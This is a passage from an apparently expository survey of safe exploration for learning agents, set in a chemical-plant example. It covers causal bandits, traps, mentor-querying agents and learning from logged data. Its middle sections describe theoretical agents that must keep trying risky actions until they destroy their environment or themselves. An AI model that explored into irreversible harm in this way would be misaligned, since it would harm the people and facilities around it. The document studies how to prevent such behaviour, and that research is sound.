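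An agent that doesn't know how many parents there are can't achieve the lowest possible regret for every number of parents. If it can set every variable, and k₁ is smaller than k₂, the product of its worst-case regrets with k₁ and k₂ parents is at least of order Tℓ^k₂. If it knew the number each time, it could reduce that product to about Tℓ^((k₁+k₂)/2). For on/off variables, with one parent in one plant and five in another, the two products differ by a factor of four.

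Shahverdikondori and colleagues also ran simulations on random graphs with eight three-valued variables, one parent and 10,000 rounds. Their methods had less than a twentieth of the regret of either a parent search followed by a bandit algorithm or a bandit algorithm run on all the actions. Having only one parent favors the parent search, but 10,000 rounds is little time to make up for the regret from searching. The methods in the simulations also differed from those in the theorems. The method that was given the number of parents used each result as evidence about every other action consistent with it. This shortcut worked well on average but can cause high regret in some problems. The method that wasn't given the number worked in phases and kept its results from one phase to the next. After the first phase, it chose the actions that had done best so far instead of picking at random.

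### Partial knowledge, when there are hidden causes

These results assume that there are no hidden common causes. If there are any, setting the leak's parents may be the wrong thing to do. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives an example that carries over to the plant. Suppose pressure is the leak's only measured parent, but half of the batches contain an impurity that nobody measures. The plant leaks if the pressure is high in a contaminated batch or low in a clean one. When the agent sets the coolant flow high, the pressure goes high in clean batches and low in contaminated ones, so the plant never leaks. If the agent sets the pressure directly, the pressure no longer depends on the impurity, and the plant leaks on half its runs whether the pressure is high or low.

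An agent that uses the graph to narrow down its options therefore has to know about some of the hidden causes. Elahi and colleagues found that it must identify every hidden cause that the leak shares with one of its ancestors, and some of those that two ancestors share with each other, but can ignore the rest. If the leak has eight ancestors, the agent has to check between 8 and 36 pairs, depending on where the hidden causes are. If it misses a relevant hidden cause, it may rule out the best action, and its regret can then grow linearly.

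The algorithm finds the leak's ancestors, the arrows among them and the relevant hidden causes, then runs a bandit algorithm on the actions that could still be best. The regret bound is a fixed amount for discovery plus a term that grows like log T. The discovery phase is not designed to avoid bad actions. In simulations with 10 to 20 variables, regret rose steadily during discovery, and the bandit phase then converged quickly. Looking for only some of the hidden causes took fewer samples than looking for all of them, but the difference shrank as hidden causes became more common.

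An agent needs this much knowledge only if it uses the graph to discard actions. An agent that kept all 6,561 options could learn by trial that high coolant flow prevents leaks, though it might cause many leaks first. An agent that wants any setting under the accepted limit, rather than the best one, can stop at the first it finds.

### When the plant changes

All of these agents face the same plant on every round. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model to do well in many altered versions of its environment without a new period of trial and error in each.

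The alterations are interventions, which might fix a variable, change its values by a rule that ignores the other variables, or choose at random among several such changes. If the agent's expected utility is within r of the best possible under every such intervention, then for almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every ancestor of the utility. The error is zero when r is zero. When r is small, the error grows in proportion to r, and the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. "Almost all" excludes environments with coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of another but never the average utility.

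The two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not influence any of the environmental variables that affect its utility, and that no single policy is best in every version of the environment.

To see how the proof works, suppose the agent decides before each run whether to clear the staff from the plant floor. Clearing the floor carries a penalty of 1 and doesn't affect leaks, while a leak with staff present carries a penalty of 10. The agent should therefore clear the floor when the chance of a leak is above 10%.

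An observer who sees only these decisions can work out what the agent knows. The observer announces that the pressure will be 9 bar on a share q of the runs, and that a leak is certain on the rest. If q is 1, the agent leaves the staff where they are, and if q is 0, it clears the floor. Somewhere in between its decision flips, and at that point the overall chance of a leak must be 10%. If L is the leak rate at 9 bar, then

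qL + (1 − q) = 0.1.

A flip at q = 0.9375 means that the leak rate L is 4%. If the same test at 5 bar gives a flip at about q = 0.909, L is 1% at that pressure, so pressure affects the leak rate.

The observer can then go back a step and set the coolant flow high without fixing the pressure. Suppose that coolant flow affects leaks only through pressure, and that 5 and 9 bar are the only possible pressures. A flip at about 0.923 means a leak rate of 2.5%, halfway between 1% and 4%, so high coolant flow must lead to 9 bar half the time. By repeating this for earlier causes, the observer can recover the whole chain. The agent could not have put every flip in the right place without having that information in some form.

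If the agent may lose up to 0.1 per run, each flip can come at an overall leak chance between 9% and 11%, so the observer's estimates of the leak rates may be off by about one percentage point. With a permitted loss of 0.2, they may be off by about two points, and the observer may be unable to tell a 1% leak rate from a 4% one. With a permitted loss of 1, the agent can clear the floor every time, and the observer can't learn anything about the leak rates from its decisions.

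The theorem also depends on the assumption that no single policy is always best. If clearing the floor had no drawbacks, an agent could do it before every run, whatever happened to the plant, and would need no causal knowledge. So the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with an option that is safe everywhere and has no drawbacks. It applies when the safe option has a serious drawback, such as shutting down the plant, and the agent must not use it too often.

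### Actions that affect the environment, and goals that change

The assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment doesn't hold for an agent that causes leaks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the theorem without this assumption. It covers, for example, a robot that moves around an industrial plant, handles tools and transforms products. In their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, the method for recovering the model assumes that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly influences and how those variables respond. The workshop version therefore doesn't prove that the agent had to learn the direct effects of its own actions, which are often what it most needs to know to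 avoid harm.

The plant might also stay the same while the agent's goals change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. They show how to extract the probability P of any transition between states from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − f times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

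√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − f))).

This guarantees little about rare harm. Suppose an action causes a leak once in 1,000 uses and f is 10%. With 50 sub-goals, the error bound is about 0.67 percentage points, nearly seven times the leak rate, so the agent might treat leaks as impossible and still satisfy the bound. The bound falls to the leak rate only when goals have more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action needs no such model. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps.

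An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to new environments. If pressure and temperature in a plant always change together, the agent may be able to reach any goal there without knowing which drives the other. It needs to know this once someone changes the plant by holding one of them constant.

Causal knowledge is useful even when the agent can't tell what has changed in its environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a method for planning with a causal model in this case. The agent tracks the probability of each combination of current state and possible change, and plans for all of them together.

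### Learning before the change or after it

The master switches show how the two sets of results are consistent. Leaving the masters on is safe as long as the plant stays the same. If a maintenance crew disconnects them from the other six variables, turning them on protects the plant only when they are the protecting pair. An agent that knows the protecting pair can then turn it on without causing a leak, but one that doesn't must search for it and, if all 28 pairs are equally likely, will cause an average of 13.5 leaks before finding it.

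With two variables at a time, learning before the change causes 13.5 leaks on average, the same as learning after it, because the trials are essentially the same. If the change may never happen, the agent does better to wait.

Learning early is worthwhile when early trials do less damage. An agent that can set three variables at a time will cause at most two leaks if it investigates while the masters still work, because it can turn off one variable while the others stay on. If it waits until after the change, it may cause as many as ten leaks before it finds three variables that include the protecting pair.

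The agent also doesn't have to learn from its own harmful trials. Richens and Everitt's theorem holds however the agent was trained, as long as its training data contain enough information to identify the causal model. Records of pressure and temperature moving together may not be enough, because they don't always show which one affects the other. But the data can include experiments run by other people. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms, and can learn that from colleagues who have already used it.

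## What if a harmful action cannot be undone?

No leak so far has destroyed the plant, so the agent could learn from each one and continue. If a single leak can destroy the plant, the agent has to avoid the fatal action before it has any evidence about that action.

### Two buttons

Suppose the control panel has two buttons, one that starts the plant and one that destroys it. The agent must press one and has no way to tell them apart. Say it presses the left button with probability p. Its chance of destroying the plant is p if the left button is the destructive one and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these chances is 50% or more. No learning method can get below 50% in both cases, because the agent has no evidence about the buttons until it presses one.

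*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version that runs over time. One action earns the agent a reward of 1 per round for as long as the agent keeps choosing it. The other moves the agent permanently to a state where every action earns 0. In a second environment the two actions swap roles. An agent that chooses wrongly learns which action was right, but can no longer use that knowledge. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of them, so over a million rounds its expected regret there is about half a million or more. Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to time.

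Adding buttons can lower the risk of a single press while raising the risk of trying them all. If one of 100 buttons is fatal, a random press carries a 1% risk of death. But an agent that tries every button to find the best one will eventually press the fatal one, unless something else stops it first.

### How resets hide the problem

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assumption, often by assuming that there are no traps. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, say that no regret guarantee is possible for Markov decision processes in general, because the agent might end up in a state from which it can't reach the best ones. The paper therefore covers only environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it will leave for good whatever it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that,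 in a much wider range of environments too, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than time unless the agent can recover from its mistakes.

The other common assumption is that the agent acts in *episodes* and its environment is reset after each one, which is realistic for a simulator but not for a chemical plant. Suppose the agent has 1,000 episodes of 1,000 rounds, and someone rebuilds the plant between episodes. If the agent presses the fatal button in the first episode, it loses about 1,000 rounds of reward out of a million and never makes the mistake again.

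Some researchers divide time into episodes without assuming that the plant is rebuilt between them. They measure regret in each episode against the best the agent could still have done, given what it did in earlier episodes. An agent that destroys the plant in episode 1 then has no regret from episode 2 onward, because no agent could earn anything from a destroyed plant. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter if they are designed for a wide enough range of environments.

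### Agents that must try everything

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a weaker goal that ignores past losses. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment it might face, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from its current situation. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this holds on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter admit that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" still counts as optimal, because every policy does equally badly there.

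So the definition permits self-destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the definition nearly requires it. Their result applies to an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. If the true environment meets one assumption, then any given event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

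The proof depends on environments that an agent of this kind can't rule out. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the plant's agent receives about 0.9 per run. It has tried an odd procedure nine times, such as shutting off the coolant for five minutes with the vent closed, and the results were poor. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real plant until the tenth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 on every run forever. If the agent never makes a tenth attempt, its experience is the same in both environments, and in the second one it misses the higher reward forever. It would then not be asymptotically optimal in that environment, so it has to make the tenth attempt. The same argument applies to every later attempt.

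The agent must therefore repeat every such procedure infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the plant, the plant has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and zero chance of surviving infinitely many.

The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call *No Heaven*, is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever. An agent already earning 1 on every run would gain nothing from a tenth attempt. The assumption allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many, as long as the agent's long-run prospects stay short of the maximum. An operator could try to violate the assumption deliberately by promising the agent full reward forever. But once the agent recognized the promise, it could stop exploring, effectively freezing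 its behavior.

"Inaccessible" also has a strict meaning. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, no recognizable kind of situation keeps coming up in which a fixed procedure would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. When an agent's own destruction is inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated*. The term suits a person or an autopilot, which can normally do a great many things, some of them fatal, and would have to lose most of those abilities before self-destruction became impossible. Cohen and colleagues compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-harm. The term doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

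The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, where "regularly" means in a fixed share of all time steps.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers several agents that theorists have designed. One uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then picks again. Cohen and colleagues state that this agent and two others, BayesExp and Inq, try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

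However, no ordinary computer program meets the theorem's assumptions exactly. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable policy without random choices can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If a program's choices are predictable, there is always a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action the program doesn't choose. The theorem also implies only that the agent will be destroyed eventually, which could be after a trillion runs.

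An agent with a more modest aim than asymptotic optimality doesn't have to try everything. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, assigns a probability to every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out 50% sure that the date will never come and 25% sure that it has already come, and it values a reward 10% less for each round it has to wait. Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at round 100 and gets 0, the probability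 that the date will ever come drops to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe action, so the agent never tries again. In some environments, it will therefore miss out on a reward of 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from a great enough height, which he never found out.

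Stopping exploration early doesn't guarantee safety either. How much AIXI explores depends on its starting probabilities, and if these make the fatal button look promising, AIXI will press it.

An agent can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out some environments in advance. The proof assumes that the agent considers it possible for a plant to start giving reward after the tenth shutdown of the coolant. An engineer would dismiss that possibility, and an agent with the engineer's knowledge of chemistry could too. An agent without such knowledge needs to ask someone who has it.

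### An agent that can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent with a mentor. On each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation, such as the composition of a new batch of raw material. It then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were, because in real life we see only whether a catastrophe happened.

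A mentor isn't enough if advice about one batch doesn't help with the next. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*: if the agent applies the mentor's advice for one situation to another at distance x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × x, for some fixed number L. The distance doesn't have to be physical. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray is usually about as worrying as a 3.1 mm spot, and if it isn't, the two must be far apart under a suitable measure of distance.

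However, Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds on which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, its worst-case regret tends to 1. The agent could then be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor would be perfectly safe.

To see why, suppose that batches differ only in their level of an impurity, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the agent must choose whether to have the vent open or shut. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and in each one a coin toss decides which vent position is safe throughout. The other position is safe at the section's edges, but its risk of catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000 at the middle. This is the steepest rise that local generalization allows when L is 1. Because both positions are safe at the edges, the agent cannot use the safe position in one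 section to infer the safe position in the next.

Suppose the agent processes a million batches and asks 100 questions. It never asks about at least 9,900 of the sections and can only guess in those, so it has the vent in the wrong position for about 495,000 batches. Each of these batches carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so we would expect about 12 catastrophes if the plant could survive them. The agent's chance of causing none is about 4 in a million, while a mentor who knows the safe positions never causes one.

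With a million sections, about one per batch, the wrong position would never be very dangerous, and an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask about every one. The proof uses roughly √(Q × T) sections, where Q is the number of questions. The expected number of catastrophes then grows in proportion to √(T/Q), which has no upper limit as questions become rarer.

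### When the mentor's rule is simple

In that example the mentor's rule is as complicated as possible, with an independent answer for each of 10,000 sections. The agent can do much better if it knows that the rule belongs to a simple enough set. Plaut and colleagues consider two definitions of "simple enough", both standard in learning theory.

The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, a set might contain rules of the form "open the vent if the impurity is above c", with a different c for each rule. For a single batch, some of these rules can open the vent and others keep it shut, but no rule opens it for the purer of two batches and keeps it shut for the other, so the VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also *smooth*, which means that nobody can concentrate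 them on a few carefully chosen points.

If an opponent can pick every situation exactly, the agent needs the set of possible rules to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner, even when someone tells the learner the right answer each time. The dimension is infinite for the vent rules, because the opponent can keep choosing batches closer and closer to c.

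The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. On each round it picks a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and considers the action that rule recommends. It then asks the mentor in either of two cases:

- With a small fixed probability, it asks whatever the situation, in order to keep learning the mentor's rule.
- It asks if the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in any situation close enough to this one.

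Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Because of the random questions, the agent rarely departs from the mentor's rule, and the familiarity check keeps the harm small when it does.

In *n* dimensions, where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. For a million rounds the bounds work out like this:

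| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Departures from the mentor's rule | 100 | 2 |
| Added risk per departure | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.5 |

In one dimension, an agent with a perfectly safe mentor has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each question takes a minute to answer, the mentor spends about 1,700 hours answering, or most of a working year. In ten dimensions, the agent asks on nearly three quarters of all rounds, answering takes six working years, and the theorem allows an even chance of catastrophe. The plant has eight variables, so its results would be close to those in the right-hand column.

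These are upper limits, so a real agent might do better. But the omitted factors raise the limits, and the natural logarithm of a million alone is about 14.

The total risk falls as the run gets longer because the agent knows the length in advance, and for a longer run it sets a stricter test of familiarity and asks more questions in total. In ten dimensions, though, the agent would need 10⁴² rounds to bring the regret down to 0.01.

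Local generalization is essential because without it, any departure from the mentor's rule could be fatal, even in a familiar situation, and the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee this while asking questions a falling share of the time, even when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are smooth.

### When the agent's actions shape what comes next

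This model compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If the agent's own actions lead the plant into a dangerous state, the comparison is still with what the mentor would do in that state, even if the mentor would have avoided it. The model also measures only catastrophe, so an agent could do well by keeping the plant idle if the mentor did the same.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues removed both limits in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Their agent tries to earn reward in an environment with traps and no resets. Its regret is the reward the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting state, minus the reward the agent earns. If the mentor would reach a good state on the first step and stay there, while the agent falls into a trap, the regret is nearly T.

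The proof shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also does well here. Local generalization now requires that, in similar states, the mentor's advice lead to similar probabilities of reaching each new state. The agent's path can then depart from the mentor's only through the small added risks that the earlier theorem limits. A departure can reduce the reward by at most T, so the regret is at most about T times the total added risk. Since that total tends to zero, the regret grows more slowly than T.

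The new algorithm asks fewer questions than the earlier one but allows slightly more risk. Over a million rounds in one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks about 32,000 questions and loses about 32,000 of a possible million units of reward. In ten dimensions, both numbers are about 530,000.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. It also needs to observe the environment's state completely and know the set of rules that contains the mentor's.

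### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's agent also asks for help in an environment with traps, but it aims for the best possible policy instead of the mentor's. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves.

The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take one of the best long-term actions with a probability greater than some fixed ε. A mentor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. In a plant without traps, for example, a mentor that chose actions at random would meet them. Always asking the mentor therefore does not guarantee the best policy.

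Since the mentor never enters a trap, any action the mentor might take is safe. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action according to *every* hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, it goes ahead, and if not, it lets the mentor act. It discards hypotheses once they become improbable enough. Occasionally it will discard the true one, and it might then enter a trap.

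For an agent that looks about a million rounds ahead, Kosoy's bounds come to roughly 32 questions, far fewer than 32,000, and an average loss of about 3% of the maximum reward. These figures ignore everything except the length of the horizon. The bound on the loss also grows with the number of hypotheses N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the bound to about 100% of the maximum reward and makes it useless. For the bound to be useful, the agent needs a much longer horizon or very few hypotheses.

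Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, whose list of possible environments is far longer and contains every computable one. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that Mentee's prospects eventually become at least as good as if the mentor took over.

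The second guarantee has the same weakness that Lattimore and Hutter admitted in their definition. It compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over *from Mentee's current position*, and if Mentee is already in a trap, the mentor would do no better. Cohen and colleagues say they can't guarantee the agent's overall safety. Exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee might generalize badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

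They tested a simplified version on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, sources of reward, and traps that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor, the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. A mentor who knows every trap is the best case for this method, and few real plants have a mentor with that knowledge.

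### Who pays if the mentor is wrong?

The four results ask different things of the mentor and promise the agent different things in return:

| Result | What the mentor must do | What the agent can match |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | Follow a fixed rule from a set the agent knows | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible environments | The same | The mentor's total reward |
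| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a best action | The best possible policy |
| Cohen and colleagues | Follow a policy that the agent considers possible | The mentor's prospects from the agent's current position |

In all four, the mentor's action takes effect in the real plant. If it is fatal, it harms the plant and the people near it, regardless of how the agent's regret is defined in the theorem.

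If the agent is scored against its mentor, the score may not reflect the mentor's errors. Suppose a mentor would get through a million batches without catastrophe 90% of the time. An agent with a regret of 0.01 would do so 89% of the time, which is almost perfect by this measure. The agent also repeats the mentor's errors, because it applies the same advice to similar batches without asking again. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent at all. Their theorems also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, so they don't cover an otherwise reliable operator who makes a mistake at the end of a long shift.

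Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so a mentor's fatal error would count fully toward the agent's regret. But the theorem assumes that the mentor never makes such an error. If a real mentor had even a small chance of taking a fatal action in some state, the agent could conclude that the action was safe because the mentor might take it, and then take it without asking.

Cohen and colleagues' two guarantees hold even with a careless mentor, because the comparison starts from whatever situation the mentor has led the agent into. They advise choosing a mentor based on the harm one fears most, for example a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery.

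### When nobody is there to ask

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. In the two-button problem, the agent can avoid the danger by pressing neither button, but then the plant never starts. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies when such an agent can do better than always doing nothing.

In their model, the agent sees each batch and either declines it, for a reward of 0, or processes it in the usual way. Processing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the usual way works for the standard material, and that the average reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from the standard. It learns nothing about the batches it declines.

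This limit on how fast things can get worse makes safe learning possible. If the standard batch earns 0.5 and L is 10, a batch at distance 0.2 can lose at most 1.5 on average, which the agent can make up later. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm processes batches only within a trusted distance of the standard, and stops processing those it finds to be harmful. The trusted distance grows with the length of the run, because the agent can make up a larger loss over a longer run. If all batches come independently from one fixed distribution, the regret grows more slowly than T, although the bound gets worse exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method is of little use in a plant that runs well at 9 bar and explodes at 9.1, because L would have to be enormous.

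If very unusual batches are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that processes its first batch without checking the distance can have an infinite expected loss. Standard bandit algorithms skip this check when they begin by trying every action.

Caution fails when every batch is unfamiliar. Suppose there will be 1,000 batches, all at distance 1,000 from the standard, and L is 1. Processing might earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time, and only a trial can show which. A single trial loses 999 in the bad case. Declining every batch is the safe choice, but it gives up a total of 1,000 in the good case. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T when the distance grows with the length of the run in this way.

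## When can passive data replace harmful actions?

An agent with nobody to ask may still have the plant's logbooks. Operators have opened and shut the vent valve for years and recorded what happened. If the agent can learn from those records what each action does, it can skip the trials.

### What the operators' records reveal

Take an older plant where leaks are common. Its records cover 1,000 runs that started at high pressure and 1,000 that started at low pressure. Operators mostly open the valve when the pressure is high:

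| | Valve open | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 90 leaks in 900 runs (10%) | 20 leaks in 100 runs (20%) |
| Low pressure | 1 leak in 100 runs (1%) | 18 leaks in 900 runs (2%) |
| All runs | 91 leaks in 1,000 runs (9.1%) | 38 leaks in 1,000 runs (3.8%) |

Opening the valve halves the leak rate at either pressure, though the bottom row makes it look harmful. The open-valve runs leaked more overall because most of them started at high pressure, which causes leaks whether the valve is open or closed.

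To predict what would happen if the agent opened the valve on every run, take the leak rate at each pressure and weight it by how common that pressure is. This gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% with the valve open, and 11% with it shut. Statisticians call this *adjustment*. If Z stands for the variables to hold equal, the general formula is

P(leak | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(leak | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

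The formula is correct if Z meets Judea Pearl's *back-door criterion*. A back-door path is any route through the graph that connects the action to the harm and starts with an arrow into the action, such as valve ← pressure → leak. Z must block every such path and must not include any consequence of the action. Opening the valve lowers the pressure, for example, so an agent that compared runs with equal pressure *afterward* would miss part of the benefit.

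The operators must also have tried both options in comparable situations. Every case must have some chance of getting the action and some chance of not getting it, a condition that Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2024) call *positivity* in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*. If operators always opened the valve at high pressure, the records would not show what happens when it is shut at that pressure. A few exceptions may not be enough. If the records include only 10 high-pressure runs with the valve shut, there is an 11% chance that none leaked, and the agent would then conclude that shutting the valve is safer.

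Passive data can also mislead if the agent doesn't act as the operators did. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (2017) includes in its definition of observational data that the learner is interchangeable with the people in the records, and a robot that opens the valve in half a second may not be. The records may also leave out the runs that ended worst. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a game in which an agent designs drones after seeing data only on surviving drones. In one scenario, a working antenna reveals the drone's position, so most survivors have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna leads to more drone losses, even though the survivors' damage makes it look like the obvious fix.

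When all these conditions hold, the agent can learn about the valve without causing a leak. The plant has already had 129 leaks, though, and they affected other people. If the operators would have run the plant that way regardless, learning from their records adds no harm. However, opening the valve on a random half of the runs at each pressure would have measured its effect just as precisely in about 600 runs, with only about 50 leaks. The plant's records are less informative per run because they include so few high-pressure runs with the valve shut.

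Records are also least useful for actions that everyone avoided. If no operator ever tried a setting, the records don't show whether it causes harm.

### When nobody recorded the pressure

Suppose the logbook lists only valve positions and leaks. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that such records can't determine an action's effect. They construct two environments that produce identical records. In plant terms, the valve makes no difference in the first environment, and 90% of runs are leak-free. In the second, each batch needs a particular valve position, which the operators read from a dial not recorded in the logbook. Nine batches in ten need the valve open. Runs are leak-free 90% of the time with the valve in the right position and 10% of the time with it in the wrong one.

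The operators always follow the dial, so both logbooks show the valve open on 90% of runs, and no leak on 90% of the runs with the valve open and 90% of the runs with it shut. But an agent that always shut the valve would avoid a leak on 90% of runs in the first plant and 18% in the second.

The records still limit what the leak rates could be. In the older plant, operators opened the valve on half the runs, and 4.55% of all runs were open-valve runs that leaked. Those runs would still leak if the valve were open every time. The records don't show what opening the valve would have done on the other half, where anywhere from none to all of the runs might have leaked. The leak rate with the valve always open is therefore between 4.55% and 54.55%, and the rate with it always shut is between 1.9% and 51.9%. These limits are called *no-assumption bounds*. The width of each range is the share of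 runs on which the operators did something else, so the range for an action that nobody took is 0% to 100%.

*Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) points out that such bounds are usually loose, and tightens them by assuming the agent knows how common each value of the hidden cause is. Suppose a plant has the same logbook totals, pressure is the only hidden common cause, and only 10% of runs start at high pressure. In the worst case, nearly all the open-valve runs took place at low pressure, where they leaked 9.1% of the time, and opening the valve at high pressure always causes a leak. The worst-case leak rate from opening the valve is then 0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 18%, instead of 54.55%.

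### Ruling out actions before any trial

An agent with a fixed limit on harm can reject actions using loose bounds. If the limit is one leak in 1,000 runs, lower bounds of 4.55% and 1.9% are enough to reject both valve positions in the older plant without new exposures. Showing that an action is safe is much harder, because the upper bound can fall below one in 1,000 only if the operators took that action on more than 99.9% of runs.

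An agent can never identify the better of two actions from no-assumption bounds alone, because the two ranges always overlap. Zhang and Bareinboim show that records from a different kind of experiment can make this possible. Suppose a manager once tossed a coin before each run to decide whether to order the crew to open or shut the valve, and the crew obeyed each order 97% of the time. Of the runs with orders to open it, 5% had an open valve and a leak. The leak rate with the valve always open must be between 5% and 8%, because we don't know how many of the 3% of runs where the crew disobeyed would have leaked with the valve open. If 10% of the runs with orders to shut it had a shut valve and a leak, the rate with it always shut is between 10% and 13%. The ranges don't overlap, so before its first run the agent can rule out shutting the valve. This works only if the order affects leaks solely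 through the valve.

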